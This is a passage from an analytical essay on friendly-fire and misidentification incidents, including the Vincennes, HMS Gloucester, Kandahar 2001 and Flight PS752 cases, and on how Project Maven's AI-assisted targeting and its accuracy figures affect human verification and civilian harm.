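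Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the first big test, an operational test of the new software in 2006. Training for the test had gone badly, and planners had rewritten some events to suit what the crews could do. The test therefore could not show whether the software, the new command post or the crews were at fault. The request to release the software still left out most of the human problems.

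In 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise Patriot shots. According to Hawley, training was not much longer, operators still moved on before they became fully proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Patriot has had major successes since then. In June 2025, American and Qatari batteries defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against an Iranian ballistic missile attack, without American or Qatari casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history and said that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base, according to 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military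 history’*. The soldiers expected an attack, and their commanders had told them which way to point the launchers, so they had much better warning than the crews of 2003, and automatic mode makes most sense in this kind of battle.

The record with friendly aircraft is harder to assess. Defense Mirror's *Ukraine Probes F-16 Jet Downing by Friendly Fire from Patriot Missile* (2024) reports that Ukraine investigated in August 2024 whether one of its Patriots had shot down one of its own F-16s. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. CENTCOM first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which could have meant a Patriot, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible,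 so the losses should not be counted against Patriot.

In the same war, an Iranian F-5, a 1960s design, bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait after approaching too low for Patriot's radar to detect it, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026). As at Dhahran, the Patriot operators had no track to question, so no check on existing tracks could have helped. None of these reports gives the number of false tracks that crews noticed and rejected, so there is no way to calculate a newer figure to compare with the two fratricides in 11 engagements.

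## Operators who misread, resolved or created wrong data, 1988 to 2020

In 2003, Patriot crews accepted wrong labels that a computer had put on aircraft. On the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, the computer had the right altitude and transponder code for an approaching airliner, but the crew gave their captain wrong ones. In three other incidents after 1988, a British officer worked out what an ambiguous radar track showed, an American air controller apparently sent a bomber his own position, and an Iranian crew used a radar that was turned the wrong way.

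### USS Vincennes, 1988: a climbing airliner reported as diving

On 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship hit the airliner with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had unusually good evidence, because the ship's Aegis combat system had taped what its radar measured and what many of the operators did at their consoles. The tapes show a steady climb. Each recollection in this table comes from a different operator:

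| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude an operator recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000, the highest it reached |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling |

The crew had already mistaken the aircraft's identity. Civil and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. The airliner answered only in Mode III, but the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters.

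The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed at the airfield until he moved it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, since atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The computer never attached that reply to the airliner's track. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator put that label on the command team's large screen.

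The crew also had a list of airline flights. Cox (2018), who directs the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor checked the list and found no match, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

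Rogers's main adviser on air defence would have seen the error if he had looked at the aircraft's altitude on the console read-out in front of him, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He testified that data meant nothing to him at that point because he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain's large screens could not show current altitudes. The console read-out gave a single figure, so an operator had to look twice to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

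One officer did see the altitude rising. He jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged it harmless because it was slow, climbing and sending out no radar signals. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, but assumed that the more advanced ship knew something he did not. Carlson's own operators had recognised an airliner's transponder code, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit.

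### Where the descent came from

The tactical information coordinator made most of the reports of a descent, calling out the aircraft's range and altitude over the voice circuit. However, his console showed the altitude rising. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for an explanation. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure of what is happening unconsciously changes the data to fit that belief.

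The inquiry also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator or his listeners confused range with altitude. The figures fit this well. As the aircraft closed from 15 miles to 10, it climbed from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. Anyone who mistook the range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would have thought it was descending 1,000 feet per mile. According to General George Crist, head of US Central Command, the coordinator reported exactly that rate of descent. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet at a range of 10 miles.

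A mix-up of this kind would not explain why several operators remembered about 7,800 feet. In one case, the inquiry found that the operator had remembered a correct reading but attached it to the wrong moment. The reading came from 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the wreckage was falling through that height. The ship's report that day described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

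A change of track number may have added to the confusion. *Vincennes* first called the airliner 4474 and *Sides* called it 4131. The ships' computers exchanged tracks and settled on 4131 for the airliner, and 4474 then became the number of a distant US Navy jet. Cox writes that when Rogers asked about 4474, an operator answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

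Fogarty's published report does not record this exchange, and it rules out the data link having given two aircraft the same number at once. But it does record that an operator on *Vincennes* briefly selected track 4474, then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, yet the ship reported its speed as 445. This is some evidence that the crew took figures for the Navy jet as the airliner's.

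The U.S. Naval Institute case study disputes Rogers's claim that the reappearance of 4474 influenced his decision. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, and by his own account the number reappeared only when the airliner was about that close. This is a good objection as far as his original plan goes. But Rogers did not fire at 20 miles because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter, even though his adviser asked him to fire. A false report could still have affected his final decision. However, 4474 could not have supplied all the altitudes the coordinator called out, because the computer dropped it about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, before the last of those calls.

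The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had several other reasons for suspicion. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The hesitation at 20 miles supports the views of Crist and Fogarty, since it suggests that Rogers was still looking for evidence.

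Crist censured the air-defence adviser for failing to verify what he told the captain, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, but he wanted the air-defence officers to confirm important reports, particularly any that change the tactical picture just before the captain fires. This rule would have been manageable on *Vincennes*, where an officer could have checked the report by reading one number.

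Critics object that the inquiry concentrated on the last few minutes and ignored why Rogers had so little time. According to the case study, he had spent half an hour racing towards gunboats that appeared to be heading home, and had followed them into Iranian waters. Carlson said the ships had enough information to prevent the attack, and that the investigators never addressed this.

### HMS Gloucester, 1991: an ambiguous track

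On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer *Gloucester* was protecting the American battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. At about 5 a.m., the destroyer's radar showed a blip moving from the coast towards the battleship. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, describes what followed in *Sources of Power* (1998).

The ship's search radar measured the object's direction and distance but not its height. American A-6 bombers had been returning along the same route for weeks, at about the speed of an Iraqi Silkworm missile and with a similar radar echo. Their crews often flew with IFF (identification friend or foe) switched off. The main difference was that the bombers flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet and a Silkworm at about 1,000.

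Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, the officer in charge of air defence, believed within seconds that the blip was a missile. According to Klein, a second radar took a little over 40 seconds to measure the object's height as about 1,000 feet. Riley then ordered the ship to fire. An Associated Press report quoted by the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island states that the ship launched two Sea Dart missiles less than 50 seconds after detection. One of them destroyed the Silkworm, which fell about 700 yards from *Missouri*.

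Riley thought he had recognised the missile because it accelerated as it left the coast, but the radar recording showed no such acceleration. Klein suggests that echoes from the land hid the low-flying missile for longer than they would have hidden a bomber, so its first blip appeared farther out to sea than usual. At 600 knots, an object covers a nautical mile in six seconds, so one that first appears a mile or two from the coast can look as if it has left the shore unusually fast. If Klein is right, Riley had noticed an effect of the missile's low altitude without realising that altitude was the cause.

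It is hard to say whether this was skill or luck. Riley's own explanation was wrong, and Klein worked out a better one only after everyone knew the contact was a missile. One success is also very weak evidence. If a skilled officer would recognise 90 per cent of missiles and a guesser 50 per cent, one correct call raises the odds of skill over guessing by a factor of only 1.8. But Riley had watched many bombers take the same route without firing at them, so he did not treat every contact as a missile. Klein's cue is also physically plausible. Researchers could test it by showing officers recorded tracks of missiles and aircraft and counting their mistakes.

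Riley had the height before he gave the order to fire, so his decision did not depend on intuition alone. His suspicion still helped, because it gave the crew a reason to get the height quickly and prepare to fire.

### Expectation and stress

The crew of *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had recently moved some to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Of the 150 radio challenges that American ships in the area had issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled for that day, and American ships had challenged only seven F-14s in the previous few weeks. Even though the flight was late, the timetable was a reason to doubt that the aircraft was an F-14.

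It is legitimate to use expectations when judging what an aircraft is, as long as they do not also change how the data is read. Suppose an officer thinks an aircraft is equally likely to be a fighter or an airliner, and that a fighter is ten times as likely to descend towards the ship. A correct report of a descent should raise the odds of a fighter to ten to one. But if the operator expects a fighter so strongly that he would report a descent whether or not the aircraft was descending, his report is not evidence, and the odds should stay even. The officer cannot tell the two kinds of report apart, and so treats the operator's expectation as a measurement.

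Three other operators supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently. They were hearing one another on crowded voice circuits, and all had heard the word "F-14".

Stress probably made the misreadings more likely, but the evidence that it caused these errors is circumstantial. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that psychologists who testified to Congress blamed a flood of technical information, poor communication and outside pressure. The Navy's medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and had to infer the role of stress from the crew's behaviour. Riley was also under severe stress, with a missile apparently seconds away, and he identified it correctly. The crew of *Sides* also read the altitude correctly, but they were not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight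 for them.

### Afghanistan, 2001: the controller's own position

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American and allied Afghan troops north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three US soldiers and five Afghans, according to the Pentagon briefing summarised in *Defense Department Report, December 5*. It also nearly killed Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader.

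The best-known explanation comes from one unnamed senior defence official, quoted in the Washington Post in March 2002 in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002). In this account, an Air Force controller on the ground used a satellite-positioning receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban outpost, then changed the battery. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own position, and he apparently sent that to the bomber, believing it was still the target's.

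StrategyPage (2002), a less reliable source, adds that he had calculated the target's position for Navy F-18s a few minutes earlier. The Navy wanted degrees, minutes and seconds, while the Air Force wanted decimal fractions of a degree, so he calculated it again for the B-52. If so, he had an earlier figure to check the new one against, but the change of format made that difficult. A latitude of 31 degrees, 36 minutes and 30 seconds is 31.6083 degrees in decimals. Few people in a firefight would notice at a glance that 31.6263 degrees is two kilometres away from that latitude.

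It is unclear how long the controller had. Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'* places the battery change in the middle of the bombing run, so he may well have been in a hurry. But he was choosing when to send the coordinates, while Rogers and Riley were deciding about an object that was already approaching.

The coordinates were accurate but for the wrong place, so testing the receiver would not have revealed the error. Reading the numbers back over the radio would not have revealed it either, because that catches a misheard digit but not a wrong position that both people have copied correctly. A better check would have been to compare the target's coordinates with the controller's own and stop the strike if they matched. The bomber's crew could also have made this comparison if they had known the controller's position, but no account records whether they knew it.

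According to StrategyPage, the Pentagon concluded that troops needed more training with the equipment. Changing the receiver might have worked better. If it had restarted with a blank target field, or had clearly labelled its own position, the controller would not have needed to remember what it displayed after a battery change.

### Flight PS752, 2020: a radar facing the wrong way

Iran put its air defences on higher alert at about 4 a.m. on 8 January 2020, during a confrontation with the United States. Shortly after 6 a.m., Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport. An air-defence unit fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, identifies the unit as a Tor-M1, a mobile missile system operated by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

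Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a human error in aligning the unit's radar after the unit had moved, which put every direction the radar measured off by 107 degrees. The authority's report said this "initiated a hazard chain", according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. The aircraft was southeast of the unit, on a bearing of roughly 135 degrees. The error shifted that to about 242 degrees, so the aircraft seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

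A rotated radar picture is internally consistent, like the readings of a steadily drifting rangefinder, so smoothing and gating could not have exposed the mistake. The operator apparently believed he was looking at an incoming threat, and by Iran's timeline he had less than a minute between detecting the target and firing the first missile.

The operator was supposed to contact a coordination centre to verify the target and get approval, but according to Iran's inquiry, he fired without clear authorisation. The military already had the information that would have stopped him. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared the flight's departure, and World of Aviation puts the clearance at 6:10 a.m., minutes before the attack.

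Canada, whose citizens were among the dead, appointed a forensic team to make its own assessment. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team accepts that a misaligned radar was likely but doubts much of the rest of Iran's account. It puts the error at 105 degrees, a figure it attributes to the Iranian authorities.

| Question | Iran's account | Canada's assessment |
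|---|---|---|
| When did the error arise? | When the unit moved about 100 metres at 04:54 | The operator probably failed to align the unit, or to notice the error, during the six hours after it was deployed |
| Was the unit operating before the flight? | It was on standby until 06:07 | It was probably operating immediately after any move |
| Could others have caught the error? | The account concentrates on the operator's decisions | The unit's commanders should have noticed such a large error |

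The dispute over whether the radar was on standby matters because four other aircraft left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the unit had moved, according to FlightGlobal. If the radar was on, each of them would have appeared in the wrong part of the sky, and anyone who compared the screen with the airport's departures could have found the error. In *Command and Control Failures*, the Canadian team acknowledges that a standby mode with the radar off would have made the misalignment harder to detect, but says Iran has not shown that this happened.

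Both accounts have weaknesses. Iran was investigating its own forces, and its account focused on the operator and left out his supervisors. Canada had few details of the unit's actions, so its conclusions about the commanders rely heavily on what standard military practice would require. According to the *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, Iran has not said where the coordination centre was or exactly what it did. It is therefore unclear whether the person the operator needed to reach would have known about the airliner.

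Canada's criticism of the commanders is persuasive even if Iran's timeline is right. The radar had moved more than an hour earlier, so the first test of its alignment should not have been left to an operator with less than a minute to act. The crew could have checked it against a landmark or a known flight before the unit was ready to fire.

### People as a source of data

In these four cases, people had knowledge that the equipment lacked, but only Riley's affected the decision to fire. Riley knew what a returning bomber normally looked like, Carlson knew of no precedent for an F-14 attack on a ship, and someone in Iran's air defences knew that an airliner was about to leave.

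People were also the source of the bad data in the other three cases. Operators on *Vincennes* replaced a correct altitude with a false one, the controller in Afghanistan apparently sent the wrong coordinates, and the Iranian crew set the radar's direction incorrectly. A spoken report or a manual setting therefore needs a check as much as a radar reading does, preferably by someone who has not already heard the expected answer. These four incidents became famous because of how they ended, whereas nobody opens an inquiry when a controller notices that his receiver has reset and enters the target again. The four incidents therefore cannot show whether people correct more errors than they introduce.

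## Project Maven and Lavender: targets proposed by machine

The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had to identify an object that was already approaching. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to drone video, is used earlier. Its software searches images for objects that nobody has picked out yet, and people then decide whether any of them is worth a strike. Lavender, an Israeli military system that became public in 2024, reportedly did something similar with people, scoring the residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants.

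In both cases a person approves the target, but that person starts from the machine's suggestion, often has little time, and may be looking at the same data that produced the machine's mistake.

### How a model proposes a target

Maven detects objects with computer-vision models. Each model is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an image's pixels into a guess about what the image shows. To train it, engineers collect thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them "truck", "tank" or "person". The model guesses, a formula measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. After many rounds, the model can draw boxes on new pictures.

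As in the camera trackers described earlier, the software discards boxes with a confidence score below a threshold. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.9 means that the pixels fit the label much better than the alternatives, judging by the training pictures. It does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance that the label is right. Engineers can measure how often labels with a score of 0.9 are right, but the result holds only for pictures similar to the ones they tested.

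The threshold matters most when targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 99 (1% of 9,900) | 55% |
| Higher | 60 | 20 (0.2% of 9,900) | 25% |

At the lower threshold, the model correctly classifies 99 per cent of the harmless vehicles, yet more than half of its alerts are false because there are 99 harmless vehicles for every launcher. At the higher threshold, its alerts are more reliable, but it misses 40 launchers. An analyst who reviews only the alerts can remove false ones but will not see the launchers that the model missed.

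The labels can be wrong too. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that Maven's team first used volunteers from the armed services to label footage. Their work was inconsistent, and some were so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

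Labellers' occasional mistakes tend to have little effect over thousands of examples, but a model learns the mistakes they make consistently. If every labeller marks a certain kind of water tanker as a fuel truck, the model will do the same, and a test that uses the same labels will count its answers as correct.

### Snow, foliage and unfamiliar ground

A model learns whatever separates the labelled objects from their surroundings in its training images. In desert footage, a truck may be a dark shape with a sharp shadow on pale sand. Snow covers the roof and blurs the outline, trees hide half the vehicle, and a camouflage net breaks up its shape. The pixels then look less like the training examples, so the score for "truck" drops below the threshold or another label scores higher.

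According to Manson, models that had become good enough in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. Their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models had trouble with snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they could not assess damage after a strike. The scores began to recover after the team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and the companies retrained their models. But this took time, and an army most needs to find the enemy's tanks in the first days of an invasion.

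More pictures of the same scene would not have solved the problem. Every frame of a snow-covered tank has the same snow in it, so the errors are correlated, and a tracker that requires a detection in three of the last five frames may get none. A person who knew that the training pictures came from deserts and that it was winter in Ukraine could have given a useful warning without looking at any tanks.

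### What the accuracy figures measured

Most of the published figures for Maven are out of date. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes the first trials, on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The computer correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days, and around 80 per cent after just over a week and a handful of software updates.

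The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links that figure to deserts, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. But engineers had trained the models mainly on desert footage, which fits better with Manson's examples of jungle and snow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), her book puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent.

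"60 per cent correct" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model found 60 of every 100 real objects or that 60 of every 100 alerts were right, and the rocket-launcher example shows how much the two rates can differ. Figures for analysts are rare. Manson said the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

Suppose the figures are the shares of real objects that Maven and an analyst each find, and that they miss objects independently. An analyst who searches the whole picture and also checks Maven's detections will miss only about 6 per cent of the objects. If the analyst only reviews Maven's detections and recognises 84 per cent of them, the pair will find about 50 per cent of the objects, far fewer than the analyst would have found alone. At the same accuracy, Maven could therefore improve or worsen the result, depending on how the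 analyst uses it. The gain from a full search by both would probably be smaller in practice, because some objects, such as a truck under trees, are hard for both to find.

The case for using Maven anyway is that no analyst can search imagery of a whole country. Manson described the ideal as software that scans vast areas and flags a few things for a person to verify. Such software can also catch what people miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions an early raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted.

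Few newer accuracy figures are available. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's models as state-of-the-art and highly accurate. In 2023, the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless said in 2026 that accuracy at sea "is not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking. Computer vision has improved a great deal since the early tests, so 60 per cent is not a sensible estimate of Maven's accuracy today, but nobody outside the military can give a better one.

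### From a detection to a strike order

Soldiers now see these detections in the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, NGA produced the computer-vision models while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform, until a March 2026 memo moved all oversight of it to that office. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has also decided to make the platform a formal program of record. By September 2026, people were using it for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

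The platform combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. In the version that Bloomberg described in 2024, potential targets had yellow outlines, while friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones had blue ones. The blue outlines depend on accurate records, so a school that a database still lists as a barracks would not get one.

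Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, moves a detection into a targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The software then generates courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that these include which unit is best placed to strike, from what direction and with what munitions. In late 2024, the military added Anthropic's Claude model, which lets commanders generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

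In Maven, a person nominates a detection as a target, a commander chooses a course of action, and an officer orders the strike, which makes it an in-the-loop system. According to Klare, officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike order in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is disputed whether Maven played any part in choosing one of them, the school at Minab.

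Critics worry more about the pace than about the formal arrangement. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets "even where a human remains formally in control". One officer in Manson's book described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been showing automation bias, or may have been competently approving a run of obvious tanks. The number of wrong detections the officer rejected would help distinguish the two, but Kraus's account does not include it.

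Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, saying that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise. Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Whitworth described this as an aim, though Airwars presents it as something Maven can already do. He also said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

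Stanley praised the platform for replacing "eight or nine systems" with a single display. This saves time, and putting two sources side by side can make a disagreement between them easier to spot, but a display that shows only the conclusion can hide it. Users can switch individual data feeds on and off, so an officer with enough time could make an independent check by looking at the radar data without the imagery to see whether it supports the same conclusion.

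American staff using Maven to help Ukraine passed on some of the information needed to check a target. From 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", often with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The recipient could use the time stamp to judge whether a vehicle might have moved, which is not possible from an outline on a map alone.

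Even when software correctly detects a vehicle, someone must still decide whether the people in it are a threat. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Looking again at the same image before the attack could not have done much to establish whether the men were a threat.

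### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. Shabibi, working with the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and the last row follows from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
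|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 could be due to chance, since with only 64 and 153 strikes, a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four or five even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

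The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on more of the work. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

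It is also unclear how much the operators used Maven. They at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". A contractor later helped them find uses for it, although its detections were still wrong more than half the time. The "after" period therefore starts closer to when Maven was delivered than to when operators found uses for it, and it includes strikes in which Maven had no role.

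The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, both from a single strike in April 2018. Airwars' minimum for the four years in the comparison is 104. An analyst who had watched drone feeds for a strike cell told The Intercept that crews in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions before a strike, such as the absence of civilians, and that these "were lessened" in Africa. He thought crews often lacked information they should have had. His account supports Airwars' view that the official count was too low, and is also a reason to examine the rules before blaming the software.

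Shabibi reports finding no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the numbers, but they aren't good evidence that Maven increased harm either. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used Maven, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases.

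The military itself may not know whether AI played a part in a given strike. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that one strike had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. A log of what the software proposed and what reviewers changed would have quickly shown whether AI was involved.

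Maven's supporters argue that better detection should save civilians. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but software could plausibly flag a child whom a tired analyst overlooks. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people "always say it will save lives" without specifying how. Faster targeting can also cancel the benefit by increasing the number of strikes. When strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25.

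### Decoys, false signals and tampered data

An enemy who knows that an army uses software to find targets has a reason to feed that software false data. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the growth of AI analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar decision-support systems, so the Americans could corrupt another country's data or have their own corrupted.

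| Planted data | Effect | How people can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The model reports a vehicle or launcher that is not real, perhaps with high confidence | Compare the picture with heat or radar readings, and look for movement and supply traffic |
| False position signal | A drone, ship or target appears at the wrong coordinates | Compare the position with landmarks or with navigation equipment that does not use outside signals |
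| Tampered training data | The model misses or mislabels a certain kind of object | Trace the source of pictures and labels, and test each kind of object on trusted examples |
| Tampered record | A database gives a false location or use for a building | Compare the entry with older copies, the log of changes and a recent photograph |

Decoys are known to hinder Maven, according to Airwars. A person who looks at the same photograph may reject a crude decoy that the model accepts, but a good one can fool both. A different kind of sensor helps more. Suppose an enemy has 20 real launchers and 60 decoys that look the same on camera, so three-quarters of the detections are false. If a heat sensor rejects 90 per cent of the decoys and keeps 90 per cent of the real launchers, 18 launchers and 6 decoys remain, and only a quarter of the list is false. However, the sensor also wrongly rejects two real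 launchers, which are then not struck. An enemy who learns about the heat sensor will try to fool it too.

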